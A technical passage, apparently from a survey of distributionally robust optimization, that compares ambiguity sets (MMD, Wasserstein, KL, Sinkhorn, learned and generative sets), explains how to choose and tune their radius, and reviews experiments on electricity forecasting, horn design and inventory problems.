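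| Ball | Radius | Bound on excess risk | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | $\eta=\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt n}\big(1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\big)$ | $2\eta\,\lVert\ell^*\rVert_{\mathcal H}$ | bounded kernel, bounded data space, $\ell^*$ in the RKHS |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | $\varepsilon=\big(\frac{\log(c_1/\delta)}{c_2n}\big)^{1/\max(d,2)}$ | $2\varepsilon$ times the steepest slope of $\ell^*$ | light tails, $n$ large enough |
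| Chi-square | $r=\frac1n\big(m+2\log\frac4\delta+2\sqrt{m\log\frac4\delta}\big)$ | $\big(\sqrt r+\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)/n}\big)\max\lvert\ell^*\rvert$ | $m$ possible outcomes, $n$ very large |

With $\kappa=1$, 1,000 records and 95 percent confidence, the MMD bound is 0.218 times the norm of $\ell^*$. The chi-square formula for four possible outcomes gives 0.231 times the largest loss, but 1,000 records are too few for the theorem to apply. It requires $n$ to be at least a large constant times $m^2/(p_{\min}^3\delta^2)$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest outcome probability. For four equally likely outcomes, that expression is 409,600 before multiplying by the constant. The chi-square radius also grows with the number of outcomes, from 0.021 for four outcomes to 0.151 for a hundred.

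Adding models to the class weakens these bounds only if it changes which model is best. In Zeng and Lam's extreme example, the class of losses is the whole RKHS, so the uniform bound for ERM is infinite while the MMD bound remains finite. The ERM bound is tighter when the class is small and its best loss has a large norm, because the MMD argument then covers many more functions than the class contains. Users cannot compute the MMD bound because it depends on the unknown best model, but it can help explain when robust training could beat ERM on unshifted data.

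Zeng and Lam tested this in a simulation with the loss

$$\ell(\theta,z)=\tfrac12\|\theta-v\|^2+z\cdot(\theta-v),$$

where $v$ is a fixed vector that the learner knows and $z$ has five coordinates, each uniform between $-B$ and $B$. The true mean of $z$ is zero, so the best choice is $\theta=v$. ERM moves away from $v$ to exploit the nonzero sample mean. Zeng and Lam compared it with MMD training over 500 trials, using a Gaussian kernel and the best radius from a list between 0.01 and 1. With $B=100$ and 200 observations, the excess risk was about 10 for ERM and below $10^{-20}$ for MMD.

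The gap is so large because the loss at $\theta=v$ is zero for every $z$. The best model therefore has the same loss under every distribution, and its worst-case risk is zero at any radius. With $B=1$ and 50 observations, the excess risk fell sharply as the radius grew, then stayed near $10^{-19}$ for all radii between 0.5 and 1. The coverage formula gives a radius of 0.49 for that sample size. In most problems, even the best model's loss varies with the data, and increasing the radius eventually does harm. Zeng and Lam say they do not mean the experiment as advice on choosing the radius.

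It is also not evidence that MMD is better than the other distances. Suppose a ball of any kind contains a distribution under which $z$ has mean zero. For any $\theta$ other than $v$, the expected loss under that distribution is $\frac12\|\theta-v\|^2$, so the worst-case risk is positive, and exact robust training returns $v$. A KL ball can meet this condition by reweighting the sample, and a Wasserstein ball meets it once the radius reaches the length of the sample mean. This is Blanchet and colleagues' requirement again, and here it is much easier to satisfy than coverage.

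### Tuning the radius when no shift is expected

For practical use, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against their own coverage formula. Its constants make the ball larger than necessary, the bound can hold without coverage, and the formula ignores the training data. They recommend choosing the radius from the data instead:

- **Holdout.** Train on part of the data at each of a list of radii, and keep the radius with the lowest loss on the rest.
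- **Cross-validation.** Divide the data into $k$ parts, repeat the holdout method with each part in turn as the validation set, average the $k$ chosen radii, and retrain on all the data.
- **Bootstrap.** Draw $k$ samples of size $n$ with replacement, each of which leaves out about a third of the records. Choose the smallest radius at which the worst-case risk exceeds the loss on the left-out records in, say, 95 percent of the samples.

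Holdout and cross-validation are used to find a radius that gives a low loss, while the bootstrap is used to find one that gives a reported risk the user can trust. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn compared these two goals in simulated portfolio problems with ten assets and 200 repetitions. As the radius grew, performance on new data improved up to a critical radius and then got worse. Near the same radius, the share of runs in which the worst-case risk was a valid upper bound rose steeply toward 100 percent. They saw this pattern in all their simulations but could not prove it. Five-fold cross-validation gave slightly better portfolios than a single holdout with 80 percent of the data for training, and its reported risks were valid much more often, but it took five times as much computation. Choosing the radius for the best performance could still leave the reported risk unreliable, so the bootstrap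 is the better choice when the user needs a dependable bound.

In all these experiments, the validation data came from the same distribution as the training data.

### Why unshifted data can favor too small a radius

Ordinary cross-validation estimates the loss under the training distribution, where protection against a shift only increases the loss. Suppose a model must give a single probability for an event that occurs in 10 percent of the training records, and the loss is the squared error. ERM predicts 0.1. Under a KL ball, the adversary can raise the event's frequency up to some limit, and the robust prediction equals that limit as long as it is at most one half. The table compares four radii when the frequency stays at 10 percent and when it rises to 30 percent after deployment.

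| KL radius | Prediction | Worst-case risk | Loss at 10 percent | Loss at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.044 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.154 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 0.511 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Validation on unshifted data gives a radius of zero, but the best radius for the shifted population is 0.154. A larger unshifted validation set only makes this error more likely. With a finite training sample, cross-validation may give a positive radius because some robustness reduces overfitting, but that radius tends to zero as the sample grows.

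### Setting the radius for a real shift

The best way to choose the radius is to validate on data that include the expected distribution shift. For each candidate radius, a hospital group can train on all its sites but one, measure the loss at the remaining site, and repeat this for every site. A lender can train on one year's applicants and validate on the next year's. The modeler then chooses the radius with the lowest average loss across these tests, or the lowest maximum loss if a single failure would be serious.

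The validation set can be small because it is used to choose only one number. In the example above, with about 40 records from the shifted population, the difference in performance between radii of 0 and 0.044 is twice its standard error. Distinguishing 0.044 from 0.154 takes about 340 records, but a wrong choice between those two does much less harm.

Shifted validation data can also show that a ball is too small. If the loss on these data exceeds the worst-case risk, the shifted distribution lies outside the ball. At a radius of 0.044, for example, the worst-case risk is 0.16, but the loss at the shifted frequency is 0.22. A loss below the worst-case risk does not show that the ball contains the shifted distribution, because a model can also have a low loss under a distribution outside the ball.

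If no shifted data exist, the modeler can describe the largest plausible shift in words and convert it into a radius.

| Distance | Description of the shift | Radius | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | a group's share rises from $\alpha$ to $\beta$ | $\beta\log\frac\beta\alpha+(1-\beta)\log\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}$ | from 10 to 30 percent: 0.154 |
| Wasserstein, order $p$ | a share $s$ of the records moves by at most $t$ | $s^{1/p}\,t$ | 10 percent move by 0.5: 0.05 at order 1, 0.16 at order 2 |
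| MMD | arbitrary data replace a share $\delta$ of the records | $2\kappa\delta$ | 5 percent with $\kappa=1$: 0.1 |

These radii measure the distance from the true training distribution, so the modeler must still allow for sampling error. For MMD, the triangle inequality lets us add the two radii. With 1,000 records, 5 percent contamination and $\kappa=1$, the total is 0.209. For order-1 Wasserstein balls, we can add the shift $b$ to the small $n^{-1/2}$ radius $a$ for sampling error, and we don't need the coverage radius. The shift raises the expected loss by at most $bL$, and sampling error accounts for at most $aL$ with high probability, so a penalty of $(a+b)L$ covers both. KL has no triangle inequality, so it is safer to recompute the radius with a cautious value for the sample share. If a group's true share is 10 percent, a sample of 1,000 may by chance contain only 8.4 percent, and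 covering a rise to 20 percent then takes a radius of 0.065 instead of 0.044.

Past data can replace the verbal description. The modeler measures the distances between samples from successive years or different sites and uses the largest as a guide. However, even two samples from the same distribution differ by chance. With 1,000 records in each and $\kappa=1$, chance alone can produce a typical MMD of up to 0.045. For Wasserstein distance in many dimensions, the distance due to chance can be larger than the shift itself. The modeler can estimate how much of an observed distance is noise by randomly splitting one year's data into two samples and measuring the distance between them.

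When the modeler cannot estimate even the rough size of the shift, they can choose the radius by deciding how much performance on unshifted data to give up. In the event example, accepting 0.01 in extra loss allows a radius of 0.044, and accepting 0.04 allows 0.154. The formula for a group's share then converts the radius into a change in frequency, which someone who knows the application can judge. A radius of 0.154 protects against a rise in the event's frequency from 10 to 30 percent, but not beyond.

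## Combined and learned ambiguity sets

When a hospital replaces its scanner while its mix of patients changes, both the measurements and their proportions change. In the four-point dataset, suppose the weights become 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and every position rises by 0.1, so that the average loss is 2.1. No KL ball contains this distribution, because its outcomes do not occur in the dataset. A $W_1$ ball must have a radius of at least 0.6 to contain it, and a ball that large also contains distributions in which 0.6 percent of the mass has moved 100 units. Two alternatives are to combine two distances in a single ambiguity set and to fit the set to the loss or the data.

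### Sinkhorn DRO

Plain Wasserstein balls have two drawbacks. Finding the best destination for each training point is hard for most losses, and the worst distribution usually sits on a few points even when the data are continuous. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, address both by adding an entropy term to the transport problem. For a transport cost $c$, a smoothing strength $\tau>0$ and a reference measure $\nu$, the Sinkhorn distance is

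$$S_\tau(\hat P,Q)=\min_\pi\Big\{\mathbb E_{\pi}[c(x,y)]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat P\otimes\nu)\Big\}.$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over the transport plans from $\hat P$ to $Q$, and $\hat P\otimes\nu$ spreads the mass of every training point according to the same measure $\nu$. The KL term penalizes plans that send all the mass from one point to one destination.

For a fixed price $\lambda$, the adversary still handles each training point separately. Each search is now the calculation that produced the exponential weights of the KL ball, so the supremum in the Wasserstein dual becomes a log-mean-exp, the logarithm of an average of exponentials:

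$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac{\lambda\tau}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\log\mathbb E_{z\sim\nu}\Big[e^{(\ell(z)-\lambda c(z_i,z))/(\lambda\tau)}\Big]\Big\}.$$

As $\tau$ goes to zero, the largest exponent dominates the average, and the formula approaches the Wasserstein dual over the support of $\nu$.

If $c$ is half the squared distance and $\nu$ is uniform over the whole line, the closest distribution to the data in Sinkhorn distance replaces each training point with a normal density of variance $\tau$. Let $\bar\varepsilon$ be the amount by which the radius exceeds the Sinkhorn distance to this distribution. For the four points with loss equal to position, the worst-case risk is $1.5+\sqrt{2\bar\varepsilon}$. At $\bar\varepsilon=0.125$ it is 2.0, and the worst distribution consists of four normal densities centered 0.5 above the training points. The order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius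 0.5 gives the same worst-case risk, but its worst distribution moves each training point up by 0.5 without spreading it out.

The spread affects the worst-case risk when the loss is curved. For the loss $z^2$ and $\tau=0.25$, the worst-case risk is 5.90, compared with 5.62 for the Wasserstein ball. At $\bar\varepsilon=0$ the set contains only the blurred dataset, so shrinking the radius to zero does not recover ERM.

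Wang and colleagues also show that the dual objective never exceeds that of a KL ball of radius $\bar\varepsilon/\tau$ around the blurred dataset. With $\tau=0.25$ and $\bar\varepsilon=0.125$, that KL ball gives a worst-case risk of 2.68 for the loss $z$, well above 2.0. The KL ball lets the adversary shift weight between distant training points at no transport cost, whereas in a Sinkhorn ball each point keeps its mass of $1/n$ and the adversary has to transport it. Sinkhorn DRO therefore gives smoother protection against movement but does not make it easier to cover a change in the proportions of distant groups.

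Training needs only loss values and gradients at random copies of the data:

1. Pick a training point and draw several copies from the normal density around it.
2. Weight each copy in proportion to $e^{\ell/(\lambda\tau)}$ and take a gradient step on the weighted loss.
3. Repeat for other values of $\lambda$, and narrow the range by bisection. (A user can also fix $\lambda$ and tune it directly.)

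The logarithm biases the gradient estimate, as it does under KL. Wang and colleagues correct most of the bias with occasional large batches, as described in the section on KL. For convex, bounded losses that are Lipschitz in the parameters, this reduces the number of draws needed to come within $\delta$ of the optimum at a fixed $\lambda$ from order $1/\delta^3$ to order $1/\delta^2$ up to logarithmic factors.

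The difficulty returns when $\tau$ is small. In the example with $\bar\varepsilon=0.125$, the exponent has a standard deviation of 1 across copies when $\tau=0.25$, and a few dozen copies give a fair estimate. At $\tau=0.01$ the standard deviation is 5, and half of the average comes from copies whose exponent is more than five standard deviations above its mean, which occur about once in 3.5 million draws.

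The modeler must also choose $\nu$, and a poor choice excludes real outcomes. For example, if $\nu$ is continuous, no distribution in the set can give positive probability to a demand of exactly zero.

### Moving the data and then reweighting them

Liu and colleagues combine the two kinds of shift directly. Their smoothed divergence is

$$D_\delta(\hat P,Q)=\min\big\{\mathrm{KL}(P'\,\|\,Q):\ W_1(\hat P,P')\le\delta\big\}.$$

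The set of radius $r$ is the union of the likelihood balls around all distributions $P'$ within $\delta$ of the data. It contains continuous distributions, which the plain likelihood ball excludes. With $\delta=0.1$ and $r=0.122$ it also contains the shift at the start of this section, because sliding the data uses up $\delta$ and changing the weights uses up $r$.

Liu and colleagues also give a version with the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. Two distributions are within $\delta$ in this distance if some transport plan moves all but a fraction $\delta$ of the mass by at most $\delta$. The distance suits measurements from an instrument that almost always has small errors and occasionally has very large ones.

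Like the likelihood ball, both versions let the adversary put some mass on the worst possible outcome, wherever it lies. The construction works for other φ-divergences too, so a modeler can use $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P')$ instead, which forbids this. Applying the KL dual and then the Wasserstein dual gives the worst-case risk as

$$\min_{\lambda>0,\ \gamma\ge0}\ \lambda r+\lambda\log\Big(\gamma\delta+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_z\big[e^{\ell(z)/\lambda}-\gamma\,d(z,z_i)\big]\Big).$$

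On the real line, this risk is infinite for $\ell(z)=z$, because the exponential of a linear loss grows faster than any multiple of the distance. The adversary moves a tiny mass very far and then multiplies its weight. Liu and colleagues rule this out by assuming a bounded data space.

The method evaluates the supremum by finding the highest loss within a given distance of each training point and repeating this for a grid of distances. For data between 0 and 3 with $\delta=0.1$, accuracy within 10 percent requires 177 distances, so the method is practical only if the search at each distance is easy.

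A simpler variant limits every move to $\delta$ instead of limiting the average move. Training is then ordinary KL training with each point's loss replaced by the highest loss within $\delta$ of it. For the four points with $\delta=0.1$ and $r=0.1$, the worst-case risk is $1.99+0.1=2.09$. For a neural network, a few steps of gradient ascent on each input can approximate the highest nearby loss, and training then gives each point a weight that grows exponentially with that loss.

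### A nearly tightest guarantee

The optimality result for the plain likelihood ball, described earlier, concerns one fixed model, whereas a bound for a trained model has to hold for all candidates at once. Liu and colleagues prove that the plain ball can fail to give such a bound. Their example uses data that are uniform between −1 and 1 and a continuous loss for models indexed by a number between 0 and 1. At any radius below $\log 2$, the trained model's true expected loss exceeds its worst-case risk with probability 1. The proof uses rapidly oscillating functions, which can be low at every training point and much higher on average.

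Smoothing removes the failure, because the adversary can move the data off the low points. For every $\delta>0$, on a bounded data space and under a mild continuity condition, the probability that the worst-case risk is too low for even one model falls at the rate $e^{-rn}$, however complex the models are.

The guarantee is nearly the tightest for predictions with this exponential rate and a mild continuity property. As $\delta$ goes to zero, the worst-case risk falls toward that of the plain likelihood ball, and no such prediction is below this limit for any model or dataset. When the plain ball fails, no prediction attains the limit, so a small positive $\delta$ is the best available. A plain Wasserstein ball with the same rate is looser. For data between 0 and 3 and $r=0.1$, its radius must be at least 0.285, and for some dataset and some loss with slope at most 1, its worst-case risk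 exceeds the limit by at least 0.258.

The optimality concerns the exponential rate in very large samples, and the finite-sample bound is much weaker. With Lévy–Prokhorov smoothing, the chance of failure is at most

$$\Big(\frac8\delta\Big)^{C}e^{-rn},$$

where $C$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta/2$ needed to cover the data space. For data between 0 and 3 and $\delta=0.1$, $C$ is 30. With 1,000 records, 95 percent confidence then requires $r=0.134$, about 70 times the radius that reproduces an ordinary confidence interval for one model. For the ten-dimensional unit cube, $C$ exceeds four trillion and the bound is useless. Liu and colleagues also warn that for a complex class of losses the worst-case risk may be very sensitive to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small.

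### Counting only differences that change the loss

All these sets limit how far the data distribution may move, even in ways that no model's loss depends on. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, limit the change in expected loss instead. Their set contains every distribution $Q$ with

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta',z)]-\mathbb E_{\hat P}[\ell(\theta',z)]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every permitted model }\theta',$$

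subject to a limit $\Omega$ on the mean of $\|z\|^2$. Wasserstein distance and MMD compare averages of smooth functions, whereas this set compares averages of the losses themselves. It also ignores changes that lower the loss, since these cannot hurt.

Because the constraint also applies to the model under evaluation, no model's worst-case risk exceeds its average loss by more than $\varepsilon$. If the adversary can raise every model's loss by the full $\varepsilon$, robust training returns the ERM model. It returns a different model only when some models' losses are harder to raise than others. In the earlier example, one model has losses 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the other has a loss of 1.7 everywhere. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ their worst-case risks are 1.6 and 1.7, so robust training picks the first model. At $\varepsilon=0.3$ the risks are 1.8 and 1.7, so it picks the second.

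The radius is easier to set for sampling error than a Wasserstein radius because it only needs to cover errors in average losses. For 100 models with losses between 0 and 3, Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius of 0.185 with 1,000 records at 95 percent confidence, regardless of the number of variables. In general, the radius shrinks at about $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of records, although richer model classes need larger constants. Fang and colleagues extend this to heavy-tailed, time-dependent, corrupted and incomplete data, provided there is a suitable error bound for a single average loss.

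The difficulty is that there are usually infinitely many models $\theta'$. Fang and colleagues draw $M$ of them at random and impose the constraint only for those. The dual then minimizes

$$s+\sum_{j=1}^M\lambda_j\Big(\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta_j,z_i)\Big)+\mu\,\Omega$$

over $s$ and nonnegative $\lambda_j$ and $\mu$, subject to $\ell(\theta,z)\le s+\sum_j\lambda_j\ell(\theta_j,z)+\mu\|z\|^2$ for all $z$. As in Kernel DRO, a function has to lie above the loss everywhere, but its building blocks are now the losses of other models. Dropping constraints on the adversary enlarges the set, so a small sample makes the reported risk too high, which is the safe direction. For piecewise-affine losses the problem becomes a convex program, and the sampling error shrinks at about $M^{-1/2}$. For a neural network, a random draw of parameters would mostly produce useless models, so $M$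 would probably have to be enormous.

### Learning the transport cost

Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, keep the Wasserstein ball but learn its shape. With Euclidean distance, the ball allows equally large shifts in every direction, even though sampling error may be small in the directions that raise the loss. They write the transport cost as $\|L^\top(x-y)\|^p$ with an adjustable matrix $L$, or as a weighted sum of several costs. They look for the set with the lowest worst-case risk among those that contain the true distribution with a required probability.

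In the earlier example, two temperature sensors have unit variance and a correlation of 0.9, and the loss is the difference between their readings. Over an order-2 Wasserstein ball, the worst-case expected loss exceeds the average loss by 1.41 times the radius with Euclidean distance, but by only 0.45 times the radius with a cost based on the inverse covariance matrix. The typical error of the sample mean has the same length under both distances, so similar radii are enough to cover it.

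The algorithm has two levels. The lower level solves the robust training problem for the current $L$. The upper level differentiates that solution with respect to $L$ and adjusts $L$ to reduce the worst-case risk. On its own, the upper level would make transport costs so high that the problem reduced to ERM. Ohnemus and colleagues therefore add a coverage constraint, which requires most bootstrap samples to lie within the radius of the original data.

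Each step therefore requires solving a full robust training problem and many transport problems. The lower-level problem must be convex and have a unique solution. The method converges only to a critical point of the upper-level problem, so the cost it finds may not be the best one.

### Letting a generative model propose the worst case

For images or time series, a ball in any simple distance contains many unrealistic distributions. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, restrict the adversary to distributions that a generative model can produce. Their main choice is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data step by step and then generates new samples from pure noise. If $P_\phi$ is the distribution it generates with parameters $\phi$, and $J(\phi)$ is its average error in predicting the noise added to real data,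 the robust problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\phi:\ J(\phi)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim P_\phi}[\ell(\theta,z)].$$

Wen and Yang prove that $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\phi)$, with $P$ the nominal distribution, is at most $J(\phi)$ plus terms that do not depend on $\phi$. The likelihood ball uses the same order of arguments, which allows the generated data to include outcomes outside the support of $P$. One of these terms involves the entropy of $P$. This term is unknown when $P$ is a continuous population distribution and makes the bound infinite when $P$ is the empirical distribution. The budget $\varepsilon$ therefore does not translate into a KL radius, and the user has to tune $\varepsilon$.

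Training starts from a diffusion model fitted to the training data and alternates between the adversary and the predictor:

1. Generate samples and compute the predictor's loss on each.
2. Adjust $\phi$ so that high-loss samples become more likely, with a penalty $\mu J(\phi)$. Raise $\mu$ if $J(\phi)$ exceeds the budget and lower it otherwise.
3. After enough repetitions, generate a dataset and update the predictor on it.

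The second step uses policy gradients, a technique from reinforcement learning, because the loss depends on $\phi$ only through random samples. The method repeatedly fine-tunes a generative model inside the training loop, and Wen and Yang reduce the computation by adjusting only the last few denoising steps. They prove convergence to an approximately stationary point, which may not be a global optimum.

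They tested the method, GAS-DRO, on hourly electricity data from the platform Electricity Maps. The models predicted the next value in a series from the preceding ones. They trained the models on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024, and tested them on 14 datasets of 312 sequences each, from earlier years in California and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The table gives mean squared errors for GAS-DRO and six baselines.

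| Method | Average of 14 test sets | California 2022 | Queensland 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0047 | 0.0509 |
| DRAGEN (Wasserstein ball in a generative model's internal space) | 0.0230 | 0.0069 | 0.0681 |
| P-DRO (generative adversary in a KL-based set) | 0.0259 | 0.0079 | 0.0820 |
| Ordinary training plus diffusion samples | 0.0271 | 0.0078 | 0.0834 |
| KL-DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0086 | 0.0831 |
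| Wasserstein DRO (approximate) | 0.0342 | 0.0073 | 0.0879 |
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0183 | 0.0946 |

GAS-DRO had the lowest error on all 14 test sets, and Queensland 2023 was the hardest for every method. Adding diffusion samples without an adversary cut the average error by 40 percent, and GAS-DRO cut the remaining error by 40 percent. Some of the gain probably comes from better generalization rather than protection against shift, since ordinary training had almost four times the error of GAS-DRO even on California 2022, the test set closest to the training data. The comparison with KL and Wasserstein DRO covers only one implementation of each, and the Wasserstein version was an approximation.

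*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025), an earlier version of the work, stated that all methods do better when the Wasserstein distance between training and test data is smaller, but the full results do not support this. Queensland 2021 is farther from the training data than Queensland 2023 (0.305 against 0.203), yet GAS-DRO's error on Queensland 2021 was only 0.0186. The distance evidently leaves out much of what makes a shift hard for these models.

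### Errors that a learned set inherits

The main objection to learned sets is that they repeat the errors of whatever they were learned from. A generative model may underrepresent a rare group with little effect on its training loss. Cutting a group's share from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, with everything else kept in proportion, gives a KL divergence of only 0.014. An adversary that starts from this model may never find the group. Learned transport costs have the same problem, so a cost fitted to the two sensors, for example, gives little protection against the failure of one, for the reason given earlier.

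Wen and Yang address this by defining a generative model as Γ-expressive if, for every possible test distribution, some setting of its parameters comes within Wasserstein distance Γ. Limited expressiveness then increases the error in finding the worst case by at most Γ times the steepest slope of the loss. For the four points with loss equal to position, Γ = 0.5 could increase the error by as much as 0.5, which equals the whole safety margin in most of the examples above. Measuring Γ requires knowing the possible test distributions. The definition also does not require the matching parameters to satisfy the budget on $J$.

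The coverage constraint of Ohnemus and colleagues keeps the ambiguity set from shrinking too far when the transport cost is learned. It is only a partial solution because its resamples come from the training data and so reflect only sampling error. Fang and colleagues consider learned costs valuable when the relevant geometry is known or can be learned reliably.

*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) trains a network to predict the center and radius of a Wasserstein ball for each trading day, and tests it on portfolios of 20 stocks over 515 days. The training objective included a calibration term that pushed the radius to cover 90 percent of forecast errors. The resulting portfolio returned 26.3 percent a year, slightly less than the 27.5 percent from a fixed radius that was almost 50 percent larger. Without the calibration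 term, the average radius fell from 24.3 to 1.0, coverage fell to zero, and the portfolio lost 10.6 percent a year.

Even with the calibration term, the radius covered only 76 percent of the errors. Guo attributes the shortfall to the parts of the procedure that favor performance and a small radius, and suggests using held-out data to correct the radius afterward if coverage matters. That correction is reliable only if the held-out data resemble the data the model will be used on.

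## Comparing the sets on data

A modeler can train the same kind of model against several ambiguity sets and see which does best on held-out data. The result depends heavily on how the held-out data differs from the training data, because only one of the sets might cover a given shift.

Suppose we have three models for the four-point dataset. Model A's loss equals the position, as before. Model B has a loss of 1.6 at every training point, but its loss rises by 3 per unit of distance from the nearest training point. Model C has a loss of 1.7 everywhere. ERM selects A, while distributionally robust learning selects B with a KL ball of radius 0.1 and C with an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.3.

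| Chosen by | Loss with no shift | Weights change to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | All points move right by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (model A) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| KL ball (model B) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Wasserstein ball (model C) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Each method wins one test. A study that included only one of these shifts would recommend whichever method happened to match it.

### A protocol for a fair test

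1. **Separate the shifts.** Keep one shifted dataset for the final test and use other shifted data, such as different sites or years, for tuning.
2. **Tune each distance on its own scale.** Search from a radius of zero up to the point where the results stop changing. Count the kernel bandwidth and the transport cost as tuning choices too, and give every method the same number of trials.
3. **Tune the baselines as carefully.** ERM with a norm penalty or early stopping should get the same tuning data and the same number of trials as the robust methods.
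4. **Test several kinds of shift.** Include no shift, a change in proportions, a small change in measurements, and outcomes that the training data lack.
5. **Report more than one number.** Give the average loss without a shift, the loss under each shift, and the computing time including tuning. Repeat the test on fresh training samples, using the same samples for every method.

Setting equal radii is the crudest way to break the second rule. At a radius of 0.1, the worst-case risk of the four-point dataset with loss equal to position is 1.99 for KL and 1.60 for order-1 Wasserstein distance. For MMD with a bandwidth of 1 and an adversary restricted to the four points, it is 1.73. A comparison at equal radii would therefore mostly show that KL was the most cautious. Reaching a worst-case risk of 2.0 takes a radius of about 0.1 for KL, 0.5 for Wasserstein distance and 0.22 for MMD.

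Tuning on the test shift is harder to spot, because a paper may report only the best result over a range of radii. In the earlier example of an event that becomes more frequent, such a paper would report a loss of 0.21, whereas a user with only unshifted validation data would get 0.25. The best result over all radii is worth reporting as a measure of what a set could achieve, but a user shouldn't expect to match it.

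The third rule matters most for Wasserstein distance. For many linear models, training against a Wasserstein ball is the same as adding a norm penalty, so if the resulting model beats unpenalized ERM, that shows only that regularization helped.

### An engineering test with very few samples

Kapteyn, Willcox and Philpott, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Engineering Design under Uncertainty*, compared KL and Wasserstein sets on the design of an acoustic horn. The designer chooses the horn's width at two points to minimize the share of the sound that it reflects back inside. This share depends on the wave number of the sound, which is uncertain. The researchers drew 5, 10 or 20 wave numbers from a uniform distribution, optimized a design for each sample, and measured its average reflection under the true distribution. They repeated this 500 times and gave every method the same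 samples.

The best possible design has an average reflection of about 0.029. With five samples, the ERM designs reached 0.044 or more in the worst 5 percent of draws. In some draws, the samples clustered at one end of the range, and the resulting design did badly at the other end.

The KL set did best. At its best radius, it cut ERM's average excess over the optimum by 66 percent with five samples, 65 percent with ten and 46 percent with twenty. It also beat a penalty on the standard deviation of the reflection. The Wasserstein set improved on ERM by less, as did a chi-square ball defined by the Euclidean distance between weight vectors.

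This is weak evidence against Wasserstein distance, because Kapteyn and colleagues confined every set to the sampled wave numbers. The restriction was reasonable, since each new wave number would have required another run of a computationally demanding simulation, but it removes the main advantage of a Wasserstein ball, its ability to move points to new places. The experiment therefore compares three ways of limiting how an adversary reweights a sample. The Wasserstein limit may even be a handicap here, because if most of a sample lies at one end of the range, correcting it means shifting weight a long way, which uses up much of the radius. The set labelled "KL" is the likelihood ball, with the empirical distribution as the first argument. That ball can usually include unseen outcomes, but here it cannot.

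The study also shows that radii are hard to put on a common scale. Kapteyn and colleagues rescaled each radius to run from 0 to 1 and tried 21 values. With ten samples, the median reflection under the Wasserstein set was 0.0321 at both 0.4 and 0.6 and 0.0322 at 1. Under the KL set, it rose from 0.0302 at 0.4 to 0.0308 at 0.6 and 0.0324 at 1. The scaling assumes that nearly all the mass might have to cross the whole range. When the samples are spread out, a Wasserstein ball contains every possible reweighting at roughly half the maximum radius, so about half of the values tried were redundant for that set.

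The reported gains assume the best radius for each set, which Kapteyn and colleagues identified using the true distribution. They found no rule for choosing it in advance, although the best radius tended to grow as the sample shrank. When they replaced the uniform distribution with a normal one of the same mean and variance, the gains were smaller, the KL and Euclidean sets performed almost equally well, and the Wasserstein set helped slightly with five or ten samples and hardly at all with twenty. In every case the samples came from the distribution used for the test, so the results concern only sampling error.

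### Bulk-calibrated contamination sets

Chen, Berrett and colleagues ran three experiments on shifted data to test an ambiguity set of their own. The set allows contamination of a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data, but only within a bounded region $B$, called the bulk set, so that an unbounded loss does not make the worst-case risk infinite. The worst-case risk is

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb E_{P_B}[\ell]+\epsilon\,\max_{z\in B}\ell(z),$$

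where $P_B$ is the nominal distribution restricted to $B$. For the four-point dataset with $\epsilon=0.1$, the risk is 1.65 if the region runs from 0 to 3, and 2.35 if it runs from 0 to 10. The region therefore matters as much as $\epsilon$, and they choose it in two steps:

1. Use one part of the data to estimate a center and a covariance matrix, and score every point by its distance from the center in units of that covariance.
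2. Use the other part, with $m$ points, to pick a cutoff for the score. To certify with confidence $1-\delta$ that the region holds a share $1-\gamma$ of the true distribution, the cutoff must include a share $1-\gamma+\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2m)}$ of these points.

With 1,000 points in the second part and 95 percent confidence, the square root is 0.043. Certifying 90 percent of the distribution therefore requires a region that contains 94.3 percent of the points, and no cutoff can certify more than 95.7 percent.

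The region still leaves out some of the distribution, so the guarantee needs an extra term for the loss there. If the region misses 5 percent of the mass, one version of this term is 22 percent of the root-mean-square loss under the deployment distribution. This is large, and a user can't compute it before deployment, so the certificate shows how the risk splits up but doesn't provide a usable bound.

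#### Inventory with demand spikes

The first experiment was a newsvendor problem with five products. Each unsold unit cost 3 and each unit of unmet demand cost 8. Training demand came from a heavy-tailed distribution, and up to 20 percent of the test demand came from a separate distribution of spikes. The baselines were an ordinary KL ball, two Bayesian KL methods, and a Wasserstein method designed to tolerate outliers.

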